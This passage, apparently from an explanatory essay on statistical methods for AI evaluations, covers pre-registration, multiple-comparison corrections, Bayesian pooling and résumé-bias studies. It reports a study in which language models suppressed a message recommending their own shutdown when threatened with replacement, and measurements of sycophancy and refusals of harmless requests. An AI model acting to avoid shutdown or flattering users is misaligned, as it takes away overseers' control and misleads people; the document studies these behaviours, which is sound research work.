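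Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, offer a general protocol for planning and pre-registering AI evaluations. It has six phases:

1. Set the goals of the evaluation.
2. Choose the methods and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and register it.
4. Run pilots and collect the data.
5. Analyze the data.
6. Draw conclusions and publish a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

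The registration can be private if the content is sensitive, and evaluators may return to an earlier phase as long as they document the changes. Because the protocol is meant for all kinds of evaluations, including ones that don't test a hypothesis, it is looser than the developers would need. For example, evaluators begin the analysis phase by looking through the data for unexpected patterns, and can then adjust the analysis plan. The original plan remains on record, so readers can see what changed. But a p-value from the adjusted analysis would have the usual forking-paths problem, and the developers should treat it as exploratory.

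Carro and colleagues demonstrate the protocol on six cases, five of which are evaluations that other researchers had already run. The cases show that the template fits many kinds of evaluation, but they don't provide evidence that using it reduces selective reporting.

### Safety Under Scaffolding

A more direct example is a study by Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, of how scaffolds affect a model's results on safety tests. A scaffold is the software around a model that, for example, gives it tools or divides up its tasks. Six models answered 2,617 questions in each of four setups, giving 62,808 responses:

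- **Direct:** the model answers without a scaffold.
- **ReAct:** the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

The questions tested for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and appropriate refusals. A program scored about 81% of the answers by comparing them with a key. A language model graded the rest, after a cleaning step removed signs of which model and scaffold produced them. This blinding makes it harder for a grader to favor one setup.

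Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main statistical model, the scoring rules and a margin of two percentage points for treating two setups as equivalent. In the paper's revised version from October 2026, which excludes 2,696 faulty responses, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. All three decreases were significant after Holm's correction. However, the 90% confidence intervals for ReAct and the critic extended only to −1.2 and −1.4 points, within the two-point margin, so the paper counts both as equivalent to direct answers. Neither would have counted as equivalent with a one-point margin, so the verdict would mean very little if Gringras had chosen the margin after seeing these intervals.

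Some individual effects were larger than the averages, and they went in both directions. The critic lowered the score on bias questions by 7.6 points and raised it on truthfulness questions by 4.1. With map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4 and fell by 16.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the average over five models changed by only 0.4. Gringras had registered tests of whether the effects varied between models and between types of question, and both were highly significant.

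The study also made five directional predictions. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a LessWrong post about the first version, Gringras reports that three of the five were wrong. The revised results are slightly different:

| Prediction | Revised result |
|---|---|
| A critic reduces sycophancy | Confirmed: non-sycophantic answers rose by 2.1 points |
| Scaffolds lead to more "unknown" answers when a bias question gives too little information | Not confirmed: the critic raised the rate from 96.8% to 98.6%, but ReAct did not raise it |
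| A critic leads to more refusals of harmless requests | Not confirmed: 32.0% compared with 30.9% (p = 0.10) |
| Scaffolds make no difference to truthfulness | Wrong: the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2% with map-reduce and rose to 87.6% with a critic |
| Safety declines steadily as scaffolds get more complex | Mostly wrong: it barely changed until map-reduce, then dropped |

The post counted the last three as wrong. In the first version, the critic had seemed to reduce refusals of harmless requests, which contradicted the prediction. After the revision, the results no longer contradicted the prediction, but they still didn't support it. The last row shows that a registered test can also be too easy to pass. The test for a downward trend was highly significant, even though nearly all of the decline came from one scaffold.

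Without pre-registration, Gringras could have presented the truthfulness result as a successful prediction that map-reduce causes harm, and readers would have had no way to tell. Gringras writes in the post that pre-registration "kept me from quietly rearranging any of this after the fact".

The paper lists the remaining departures from the plan, which include a different statistical model, a sixth AI model and a misconfigured limit on answer length. It also reports 18 versions of the main analysis, although the plan called for at least 1,000. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18, so these changes are unlikely to explain that result. The small effects of ReAct and the critic are less robust, because they were significant in only 12 and 15 versions, respectively.

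An analysis plan can't prevent some problems. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. A bug in the program that read the answers also created a false 48-point difference on one test, which Gringras caught by reading the raw responses.

A follow-up experiment also departed from its own registration. The plan called for new questions, but all 600 that Gringras used were already in the main dataset. The revised paper also counts failed and unreadable responses that the plan excluded, and it does not apply the registered tests. Because of these last two changes, it presents the results as descriptive rather than confirmatory.

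Gringras had not predicted the most useful finding. Map-reduce usually removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions when it split them up. In a separate run on 200 questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the lost safety in four models, but none in Llama 4. Much of the apparent harm thus seems to come from how the scaffold changed the test. Gringras could still explore this after pre-registering, and readers can see from the pre-registration that the explanation came after the data.

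### Objections to pre-registration

The evidence that pre-registration works is mixed. Maziarz cites a finding that researchers did not report all their planned hypotheses in about half of pre-registered psychology experiments. But a study of economics experiments found less selective analysis when researchers had registered a sufficiently detailed plan. Both results would make sense if registration helps mainly when the plan is specific and someone compares it with the published paper.

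Maziarz argues that even a perfect plan allows what he calls "pre-hacking". Researchers often know which designs tend to produce publishable results, so they can register one of those. A drug company might enroll only the patients most likely to benefit, or compare its drug with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that mimics the side effects. Both trials could follow their plans exactly. If many teams choose designs this way, the literature will contain many careful studies that contradict each other.

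The assistant's developers could pre-hack by choosing a source of prompts in which question marks usually come with confusing requests. Their p-value would be valid for those prompts, but it would be little evidence about question marks elsewhere. Registration at least makes the choice of prompts visible. It is better to register several reasonable sources and graders and report all the results. Maziarz suggests analyzing data in many defensible ways as one alternative to relying on pre-registration alone.

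Szollosi and co-authors, whose 2020 paper Maziarz summarizes, object for a different reason, arguing that a result is credible when a good theory explains it and that correct use of statistical tests cannot make up for a poor theory. Gringras's prediction about "unknown" answers illustrates the problem. With a critic, models did say "unknown" more often when a question gave too little information, which looks like less bias. But when the question contained the answer, their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The critic seems to have made them more reluctant to answer, so the prediction could have come true without any reduction in bias.

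This objection identifies a real limit of registration but doesn't justify skipping registration. A registered test of feature B could show that the difference is not a product of the search. The developers would still need a separate argument about why question marks matter.

A more practical worry is that AI experiments take so little time that developers can secretly run one before registering it. A run of the assistant might take an hour, whereas a clinical trial would take years. If the assistant is set to give the same answer every time, a dry run on the registered prompts would show developers the exact result in advance.

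Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages researchers from collecting results before they register a plan, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, and the earlier results would then no longer match it. This is probably a weaker deterrent in AI than in medicine, since AI developers can simply rerun the experiment under the changed plan.

However, a dry run does no harm if the final test uses prompts that did not exist when the developers registered the plan. Even if they tried 30 features in private, a registered feature that makes no difference still has only a 5% chance of passing on the new prompts. But they must not present the dry run as the test. If they ran the study on 14 batches of prompts and registered it only after one had succeeded, the risk of a false discovery would be 51%. They can rule this out by using prompts that users send after the registration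 date or by letting an outside evaluator choose the prompts.

The developers could still abandon a failed study and register another, but a public registry would show both plans. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, considers such a registry and a venue that would publish results whether positive or not. It concludes that the idea is probably not worthwhile, partly because reviewing the work takes experts' time and a registry could draw attention to dangerous research. It favors cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

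### Exploring first and confirming afterward

Because AI experiments are inexpensive, the developers can also easily draw a second sample, as Peirce recommended. They can search the first 10,000 prompts in any way they like, with no correction, if they treat the results only as ideas. They then register the few ideas that seem most worth testing and collect new prompts to test them. The correction has to cover only the registered tests, however many features the developers looked at before.

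Both steps need the same version of the assistant. If feature B fails on the new prompts after an update, the developers won't know whether the original difference arose by chance or the update removed a real tendency. They can keep a copy of a model they host themselves, but if another company runs the model, they should use a dated version if there is one. Gringras accessed one model under the name "mistral-large-latest", and a company can redirect a name like that to a newer model. The developers can also rerun a few hundred of the original prompts alongside the new ones to see whether the overall deviation rate has changed.

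The developers should report any registered test that fails, even if the new data suggest a better idea. They should register that idea separately and test it on a third set of prompts, because testing it on the second set would reuse a holdout. A third set requires little beyond computing time and grading, so there is rarely a good reason to reuse the second.

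## Whether the number of comparisons should matter

Nearly all of these precautions assume that the number of features the developers try affects what they should believe about any one of them. Some epidemiologists, statisticians and philosophers disagree. Suppose one developer tests only feature B, the question mark, and gets a p-value of 0.006. A colleague tests 34,280 slices of the same prompts, including feature B. Both see the same 68 deviations in 1,000 prompts, but with a Bonferroni correction only the first can report a difference.

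### The case against correcting

The argument against treating the two developers differently goes like this:

1. What they should conclude about a feature depends on the data about that feature.
2. Tests of other features do not change those data.
3. So tests of other features should not change the conclusion.

In *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, Perneger (1998) says the method's main weakness is that the interpretation of a finding depends on how many other tests someone ran. Savitz and Olshan (1995) complain in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data* that people often doubt a finding because of its context rather than the methods that produced it.

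Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argues that routine corrections rest on a "universal null hypothesis", which makes chance the default explanation for what researchers observe. Rothman objects that empirical research instead assumes nature follows regular laws, and adds that reducing false alarms means missing more real effects.

The point about missed effects is correct, but the one about the universal null hypothesis is weaker. Frane replies that the Bonferroni correction still limits the chance of any false positive when only some of the null hypotheses are true, so the developers can use it without believing that every deviation is a slip. Even if the assistant's behavior is perfectly regular, most of the 34,280 slices may be unrelated to it.

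The likelihood principle gives the first premise formal support. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data. According to the principle, all the evidence the data provide for one hypothesis over another is contained in the ratio of their likelihoods. For feature B, separate deviation rates of 6.8% and 4.8% make the data about 32 times as probable as a shared rate of 5% does. This ratio is the same for both developers. A p-value violates the principle because it also counts larger differences that nobody observed.

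### How easily a search would have found something

In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) rejects the first premise. For Mayo, data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it probably would not have passed so well if it were false. That probability depends on the whole procedure. If question marks make no difference, the developer who tested only feature B had a 0.6% chance of such a strong result. A colleague who searches 34,280 slices and reports whatever stands out is almost certain to find one that strong in some slice.

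Mayo gives the example of a researcher who, after a medical trial finds no benefit, searches the data for a subgroup of patients who did better with the treatment. Critics could object that the claim is about the subgroup the researcher found, so the chance of finding some other subgroup is irrelevant. Mayo answers that the test is supposed to prevent researchers from mistaking chance for a real effect, and any of the subgroups could have led to that mistake.

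By this reasoning, selection matters more than the number of tests. If the colleague had planned to report feature B whatever the result, and tested the other slices out of curiosity, the chance of a misleading result for feature B would still be 0.6%. The correction is necessary when the colleague reports feature B because it stood out.

Likelihoods alone cannot make this distinction. The feature that lists the 500 prompts with deviations gives the data a probability of 1, while the 5% slip rate gives them about 10^−862, so the likelihood ratio favors the list by a factor of about 10^862. Supporters of the likelihood principle can reply that the ratio measures only what the data contribute, and that belief also depends on how plausible the list was beforehand.

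The second premise has a problem too. Mayo-Wilson (*Bamboozled by Bonferroni*, 2024) points out that tests of other hypotheses can be evidence about the first one if the hypotheses are connected. Results for 33-year-old women are evidence about whether a drug works for 34-year-old women, but a researcher should not lose confidence in a cancer drug after wondering how El Niño affects the stock market. If exclamation marks and commas made no difference to the assistant, the developers would have some reason to doubt that question marks do. A null result for French prompts would be much less relevant.

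### Priors over features

Bayesian statistics combines the data with a prior, which is how plausible a hypothesis was before anyone saw them:

odds afterward = Bayes factor × odds before.

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the feature matters than if it does not. Suppose two features both have a Bayes factor of 50. If the odds that the first matters were 1 to 1,000 before we saw the data, they are now 1 to 20, so it probably still doesn't matter. If the odds for the second were 1 to 5, they are now 10 to 1.

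Feature B's ratio of 32 uses the deviation rates that best fit the data, so it is not a proper Bayes factor. A Bayes factor averages over all the differences that the developers considered possible. If they expected real differences to be around two percentage points in either direction, the Bayes factor would be about 8. Prior odds of 1 to 5 would then become 8 to 5.

The length of the list matters because it affects the prior. The average prior is the number of features that the developers expect to matter divided by the number of features on the list. If they expect ten of the 34,280 slices to matter, the average prior is 1 in 3,428, and a Bayes factor of 50 only raises a typical slice to odds of about 1 to 69. If they include all 10^40 ten-word phrases and expect a billion of them to matter, the average prior is 1 in 10^31. As the list grows, the average prior approaches zero unless the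 number of real tendencies grows as fast as the list.

The same reasoning applies to the list of 500 prompts. Suppose the developers spread their prior over every possible list, giving each prompt a 5% chance of being on it. The average probability of the data then equals its probability if the slips are random, so the Bayes factor for "there is some such list" is 1.

But this restores only part of the correction, because the prior depends on how many features could matter, not how many the developers tested. Someone who tests a single phrase chosen at random from the 10^40 needs no Bonferroni correction but still has a tiny prior. Someone who tests all 34,280 slices can keep prior odds of 1 to 5 for prompt length if there was already good reason to suspect it. These unequal priors express in numbers Cournot's judgment about which divisions are natural to examine.

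Mayo objects that a low prior misdescribes the problem with a result found by searching. The claim may be believable, but the test was unlikely to show that it was false if it was. Lowering the prior only because a search produced the feature would also break the Bayesians' own rules, since the plausibility of a hypothesis should not depend on the experiment used to test it. Mayo's objection seems right when a reader learns only about the winning feature. Developers who have all the results and wrote down their priors beforehand are in a much better position to judge the claim.

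Mayo's criticism is less convincing about stopping rules. Under the likelihood principle, it does not matter whether the developers planned to stop at 10,000 prompts or stopped because they liked the result. Mayo argues that they could therefore always reach strong Bayesian evidence for an effect that isn't there. That is true if they refit the alternative hypothesis to the data each time they look. But if they fix it in advance and the null hypothesis specifies an exact deviation rate, the Bayes factor is an e-value, and the chance that it ever reaches 50 is at most 2% when the feature makes no difference. Searching many slices is more dangerous, because a 2% chance for each of 34,280 slices still allows almost 700 false positives on average.

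### Partial pooling

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, propose changing the estimates instead of the thresholds. They treat the true effects in different groups as draws from a common distribution, and pull each group's estimate toward the overall mean. For the assistant, the formula is

pooled rate = overall rate + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (slice's rate − overall rate),

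where s is the standard error of the slice's rate and τ is how much the true rates typically vary between slices. A small slice has a large s, so its estimate moves a long way. If τ is one percentage point, the results are as follows:

| Slice | Prompts | Observed rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A (long prompts) | 1,000 | 14% | 11.1% |
| Feature B (question mark) | 1,000 | 6.8% | 6.2% |
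| A three-feature slice with eight deviations | 50 | 16% | 6.0% |

The small slice had the highest observed rate, but now ranks last.

In practice, the model estimates τ from the data. Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with a study of eight schools that coached students for the SAT, a college admission test. The estimated benefits ranged from −3 to 28 points, but their standard errors were 9 to 18 points, so the true benefits may have hardly differed between schools. Pooling narrowed the range of estimates to 5 to 11 points. They then simulated schools whose true effects varied only a little, and compared every pair. Without pooling, at least one difference was significant in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With pooling, the figures were 5% and 89%.

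Unlike a Bonferroni correction, pooling adapts to how much the groups really differ. Average mathematics scores differ considerably between US states, and when Gelman and colleagues compared them, pooling allowed more confident conclusions than the usual FDR correction.

They argue that effects in social science are almost never exactly zero, so the main danger is getting the sign or size wrong. But their title includes "usually", and they accept that controlling the FDR may make sense in genetics, where a few real effects are mixed in with a vast number of zeros. A search through 34,280 slices is probably more like genetics than like the eight schools example.

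Pooling can also make a good estimate worse. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that this is most likely when a group's own estimate is already precise or its true value is far from the center. Both may apply to feature A. If long prompts really have a 14% deviation rate, the pooled estimate is almost three points too low. A distribution that allows for a few extreme slices would reduce this problem. Pooling does seem to help find the worst group. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports simulated medical trials in which one subgroup did not benefit. Pooled estimates ranked that subgroup last in 63% to 67% of runs, compared with 51% for ordinary estimates.

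The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) states that the software needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons because a single model estimates all the parameters at once. This claim is too strong, because the protection comes from pulling the estimates toward each other, and a single model with very vague priors does little of that.

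A later study from the institute, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the difference. It used HiBayES to find out what makes language models take actions that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting the model down. The researchers varied 12 factors independently in 11 simulated environments and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six factors were strategic, such as a threat to replace the model, and six were not, such as the date. The two groups predicted the behavior about equally well.

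The team used an uninformative prior, so their analysis offers little automatic protection against chance findings. Estimating every factor separately for each model in each environment would produce about 3,000 effects. Even if every true effect were zero, about 150 of the 95% intervals would exclude zero. Their main results average over models and environments, so chance findings are much less of a concern there.

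Järviniemi and colleagues also faced a form of selection that no prior over features would fix. In their first environments, the models typically never misbehaved, so the team had to modify the environments until they did. Suppose researchers do this with a threat to the model always present, and then remove the threat. Misbehavior will probably become less common even if the threat made no difference, because they chose the other details to produce misbehavior when the threat was present. The team therefore tested its modifications on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This illustrates Mayo's point, since readers could not tell from the final data alone how the researchers had arrived at the environment.

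### Which tests belong together

Anyone who corrects for multiple comparisons has to decide which tests to count. Statisticians call the counted tests a family, and the conventions for choosing one can be arbitrary. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) describes an experiment that gives different doses of a drug to animals of different genotypes. When there is one outcome, researchers often correct for the number of doses they compare within a genotype. When the outcomes are 20,000 genes, they usually correct for the number of genes but ignore the other doses and genotypes, even though the experimental design is the same.

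*Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024) argues that the correction should match the claim. If the developers claim that at least one of 30 features matters, each test is another chance to be wrong, so they should correct for all 30. If they make a separate claim about question marks, the other 29 tests are irrelevant. This reasoning holds for features they would have reported whatever the result. But if they search 30 features and write only about the one with the strongest result, they are in effect claiming that at least one feature matters, even if their report mentions only question marks.

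A sensible family is therefore every test from which someone selected the reported result. The family grows when someone else selects from several teams' results. Suppose 20 teams study the same model, and each keeps its own risk of a false discovery at 5%. If there is nothing to find, the chance that at least one team reports something is 64%. A journalist who writes only about the most striking result has selected it from all 20 searches, even though no team made a mistake. Mayo-Wilson asks whether researchers, journal editors or funding agencies should adjust for multiple comparisons. If selection is the problem, whoever selects the result should adjust for it, and they can do so only if every team reports how many features it tried.

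Partial pooling still depends on the choice of family. If the developers add thousands of slices with almost identical true rates, their estimate of τ might fall from 1 percentage point to 0.2. The pooled rate for feature A would then drop from 11.1% to 5.7%, even though nothing about the long prompts had changed.

Some researchers avoid corrections by not giving yes-or-no verdicts. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), an experiment with human participants, makes no adjustment for multiple comparisons because it reports effect sizes from a Bayesian model instead of verdicts. This is reasonable as long as readers consider all the estimates together, but a reader who picks out the largest will still tend to overestimate that effect.

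### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long debated whether data support a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis predicted the data than when someone constructed it to fit them (accommodation). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the 19th century. William Whewell thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck, while John Stuart Mill thought that such successes impressed only the ignorant.

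John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that when a hypothesis is proposed makes no difference by itself. People who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have an independent reason for it, and that reason is what makes it more credible. If a developer predicted feature B because the assistant's training data contained few questions, the others should give weight to that reason, but they should give no extra credit if the prediction was just a lucky guess.

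The philosopher Patrick Maher imagined someone who correctly predicts 99 coin flips and then says that the next will be heads. Another person sees the same 99 flips first, recites them, and makes the same prediction. Most people would trust the first person more, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. The developers' success is much weaker evidence, because passing a test at the 5% level is far easier than predicting 99 coin flips. If a language model registers 100 worthless features in advance, about five will pass by chance, so the number of attempts matters for predictions too.

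In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest that accommodation is a problem only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. This explains why some accommodated hypotheses are acceptable. For example, the developers estimated the assistant's overall deviation rate at 5% from the same 10,000 prompts that support the estimate, but they adjusted only one number to fit the data. A list of the prompts that caused deviations would involve a separate choice for each of the 10,000 prompts, so it could have fitted any result. On this view, a feature found by searching can be as credible as one predicted in advance, provided that the search was limited or a holdout confirmed the result.

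Hitchcock and Sober doubted that severity could separate legitimate from illegitimate ways of using the same data twice. Mayo (2008) replied that they had misapplied the idea, which takes double use into account without condemning every case of it. The disagreement has little effect on what the developers should do. The developers' estimate of the overall rate would very probably have been different if the true rate had been 10%, so it also passes Mayo's test, while the list fails both tests.

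### What each error costs

Even if everyone agreed about the evidence, the developers would still have to decide what to do with it. Mayo-Wilson criticizes standard corrections for treating all null hypotheses alike and ignoring the size of effects, even though some diseases are far more serious than others. Deviations also differ in seriousness, since missing a feature that makes the assistant give wrong medication doses is much worse than missing one that affects its formatting.

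A false alarm may lead only to a retest. If the odds that a feature matters are 1 to 20, a reliable retest is worth running when catching a real tendency is worth more than 21 times the cost of the retest. Catching a tendency to give wrong medication doses easily meets that standard.

Suppose the developers test 1,000 features, each present in 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts. Ten of the features raise the deviation rate by two percentage points, and the rest have no effect. With a Bonferroni correction, the developers would find about one of the ten. With an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, they would find about eight, along with about 50 false ones. They could then retest these roughly 58 features on new prompts, applying a Bonferroni correction for the number retested. With 12,000 prompts per feature, half with the feature and half without, they would confirm about seven of the ten, with at most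 a 5% risk of confirming any false one.

Testing each feature separately would take about 700,000 prompts. Researchers could use far fewer by varying many features independently in the same prompts, as Järviniemi and colleagues did.

The approach works less well when deviations are very rare. If the assistant leaks a confidential document once in 100,000 prompts, confirming that some feature doubles this rate would take about five million new prompts. The developers might then reasonably add an inexpensive safeguard for prompts with that feature right away, while still describing the feature as unconfirmed.

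## From a confirmed difference to a revised account of the system's goals

Suppose feature A, prompt length, passes a registered test on new prompts, and the fictional assistant does deviate on about 14% of prompts over 500 words and 4% of the others. The developers now know that the deviations are not all slips. They still don't know whether the assistant has some goal other than carrying out requests, because the same difference could have several causes.

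### Rival readings

| Reading | What might happen with long prompts | What would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | The assistant loses track of some instructions | Asked separately, it cannot list the instructions it missed, and its mistakes have no common direction |
| A goal that depends on context | It tries to keep its replies short | Nearly all deviations shorten the reply, even when the request is easy |
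| An artifact of the grader | The grader overlooks parts of long answers | People who grade the same answers find no difference |
| A correlated feature | Contradictory instructions cause the deviations, and long prompts contain more of them | Lengthening a prompt without adding a contradiction makes no difference |

More than one of these can be true at once. Limited ability and a different goal are probably the hardest to tell apart, because both produce real deviations. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the table questions in *Measurement Under Selection* with names from partway along the chain, it may have lost its place or stopped early to save effort.

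Asking the assistant to list the instructions it missed is informative only if it can't, in which case it probably misread the prompt. An assistant that can list them may still have failed to act on information it had, like the grid-world agents that walked into walls they had correctly reported.

The direction of the mistakes can mislead too, because a forgetful assistant also shortens many replies by leaving things out. The developers could therefore write long prompts that include an instruction to answer in a single sentence. A forgetful assistant would sometimes miss that instruction and write too much, which an assistant that wanted short replies would rarely do.

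### Changing only the feature

To find out whether length itself matters, the developers can take 1,000 short prompts and write a second version of each that makes the same request in more than 500 words. Let b be the number of pairs in which the assistant deviates only on the long version, and c the number in which it deviates only on the short one. If length makes no difference, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

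z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Suppose the assistant deviates on 140 long versions and 40 short ones, including 20 prompts where it deviates on both. Then b, the number of prompts where it deviates only on the long version, is 120, and c, the number where it deviates only on the short version, is 20, so z is about 8.5. If contradictory instructions were the real cause, b and c would be roughly equal, because lengthening the prompts added no contradictions.

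A single pair with different outcomes is very weak evidence. If every answer has a 5% chance of a slip, the outcomes of two runs of the *same* prompt will differ 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). The developers should expect about 95 such pairs in 1,000 even if length has no effect.

It is also hard to change only a prompt's length. Extra sentences may distract the assistant, and repeating the request may emphasize it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), a language model suggested features that might affect decisions, then edited each input to add or remove them. A second check, meant to catch edits that also changed something else, removed 42% of the suggested features. The developers should lengthen their prompts in several ways and see whether the results agree.

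Different signals of the same trait may not change a model's answers in the same way. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. They signaled the user's race by a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. Different lists of names for the same group changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99, but the correlation between the effects of dialect and those of the other signals was only about 0.49. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals made favorable answers more common for Black users than for White users, and others made them less common. The results of a test that uses only names may therefore not generalize to other signs of race.

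### Names on résumés

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used this kind of test on hiring decisions. A model that chooses candidates by their qualifications should make the same decision about a résumé regardless of the name on it. Karvonen and Marks gave models about 110 real IT résumés and varied the names to suggest the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female). Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the main results are averages over the four.

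With simple prompts, the interview rates of four open-weight models differed by race by at most about two percentage points. The team then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from almost no gap to gaps of 6 to 9 points.

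Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the experiments, the gaps reached 12 points and always favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they removed the phrases. The models' explanations did not help, because none of those the team examined mentioned race or gender. Arcuschin and colleagues give an example of this problem using two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one application and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

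A name can suggest more than race, such as age or social class. Karvonen and Marks therefore also tried résumés that mentioned either a historically Black college or a mainly White one of similar standing, and found gaps in favor of the Black colleges. They then used a separate set of invented scenarios to find the direction in which the open-weight models' internal activity differed, on average, between scenarios about Black and White people, and did the same for men and women. When they moved the activity to the midpoint along each direction as the models processed the résumés, the gaps fell below 2.5 points, including those for colleges.

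The success with colleges is good evidence that the models were responding to something like race, and not just to unusual names. It is not conclusive, because the direction may also encode other things that the models associate with race.

Later studies mostly agree about who benefits. Arcuschin and colleagues used the same résumé dataset with seven models and had them reason before deciding. Five models favored women and five favored candidates with Black-sounding names, with gaps of about 3 to 5 points.

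Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built new candidate profiles for about 6,000 real job postings and tested 14 models on 24,024 candidate pairs each. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favored Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results are not significant after a Bonferroni correction. The other four showed no significant gap. The only older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, chose only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 points in favor of White-sounding names (z ≈ 13.7). Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how companies train their models, but with only one model from 2023, they can't tell a trend from a peculiarity of that model.

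Neither study compared simple with realistic prompts, so the evidence that context makes the gaps larger still comes mainly from Karvonen and Marks. The small gaps that Gao and colleagues found with short prompts are consistent with that claim.

The evidence suggests that many recent models lean toward Black and female candidates when deciding whom to interview in an American setting. It gives less support to the broader claim that these models have a goal of advancing such candidates, because some of the behavior that goal should produce does not occur. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that for the same résumé, a model was more likely to hire a woman but recommended lower pay for her. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on nameless résumés from Singapore in which details such as languages and hobbies hinted at the candidate's ethnicity and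 gender. Chinese and Caucasian men did better than Malay and Indian women. This comparison mixes ethnicity with gender, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general goal of helping women or minorities.

### Several findings with one cause

A search may confirm several features that all reflect one tendency. For example, five of the six patterns that JANUS confirmed involved long chains of look-ups. Arcuschin and colleagues report six findings for Claude Sonnet 4 on the hiring task, four about gender and two about Black-sounding names. The gender findings differ mainly in how the edits signaled gender, such as by changing a pronoun or a first name. The six findings are evidence of two tendencies, so counting them as six independent failures of the description "chooses by qualifications" would overstate the evidence against that description.

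The same applies to Bayes factors. Two independent findings that each have a Bayes factor of 10 give a combined factor of 100, but if the second finding only repeats the first, the combined factor is still 10.

Pope and colleagues reduce such repetition by grouping validated hypotheses whose scores rise and fall together on the same answers and keeping a few from each group. The developers can also build one feature into the predicted rates p(x) and see which other differences remain. In the version of their data where long prompts contain more contradictory instructions, the deviation rate was 17.8% for all prompts with a contradiction and 2.0% for the rest. If p(x) uses those two rates, it predicts about 163 deviations for the long prompts, which had 140. The average residual for long prompts falls from +9 points to about −2.

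If p(x) is instead based on length, at 14% for long prompts and 4% for short ones, it predicts 166 deviations for the 1,900 prompts with contradictions. They had 339, so their average residual is still about +9 percentage points. Length therefore cannot account for the high rate among prompts with contradictions, although contradictions can account for the high rate among long prompts. If nearly all long prompts and almost no short ones contained contradictions, the developers would need to write long prompts without contradictions and short prompts with them to separate the two effects.

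### An exception or a new goal

The simplest way to revise the attribution is to keep the goal and add an exception: the assistant carries out requests as stated, but deviates on 14% of prompts over 500 words and 4% of others. This raises the average log-probability of the original 10,000 outcomes from −0.199 to −0.192, a total gain of about 69. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for deciding whether to use a more complicated model, the gain must exceed half the logarithm of the number of observations for each added parameter, which is 4.6 here. Feature A is well above that threshold, while feature B, the question mark, is below it with a gain of only about 3.5.

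An exception is probably the better choice if long prompts simply overload the assistant. It still carries out 86% of long requests, and any replacement goal would have to predict those successes too. Adding an exception also doesn't require knowing what the assistant is trying to do when it deviates.

Replacing the goal makes more sense when a new one explains several exceptions together and makes a further prediction that the developers can test. For example, they might propose that the assistant gives the shortest reply the user is likely to accept. This would explain the trouble with long prompts if they usually call for long answers. It also predicts trouble with short prompts that call for long answers, such as "write a 3,000-word story". If the assistant handles those prompts as reliably as other short ones, the developers should keep the old goal with its exception.

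Developers can make any account of a system's goals fit the data by adding enough exceptions. Listing all 500 prompts that caused deviations as exceptions would make this account fit perfectly. The developers should therefore add an exception only if it holds on new prompts.

A rare exception can still be serious for an employer. GPT-3.5 Turbo made different decisions about the two candidates in only 5.8% of the pairs that Gao and colleagues tested. A goal of favoring White candidates would predict few of the model's decisions, so this difference is better described as an exception.

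### What finding nothing shows

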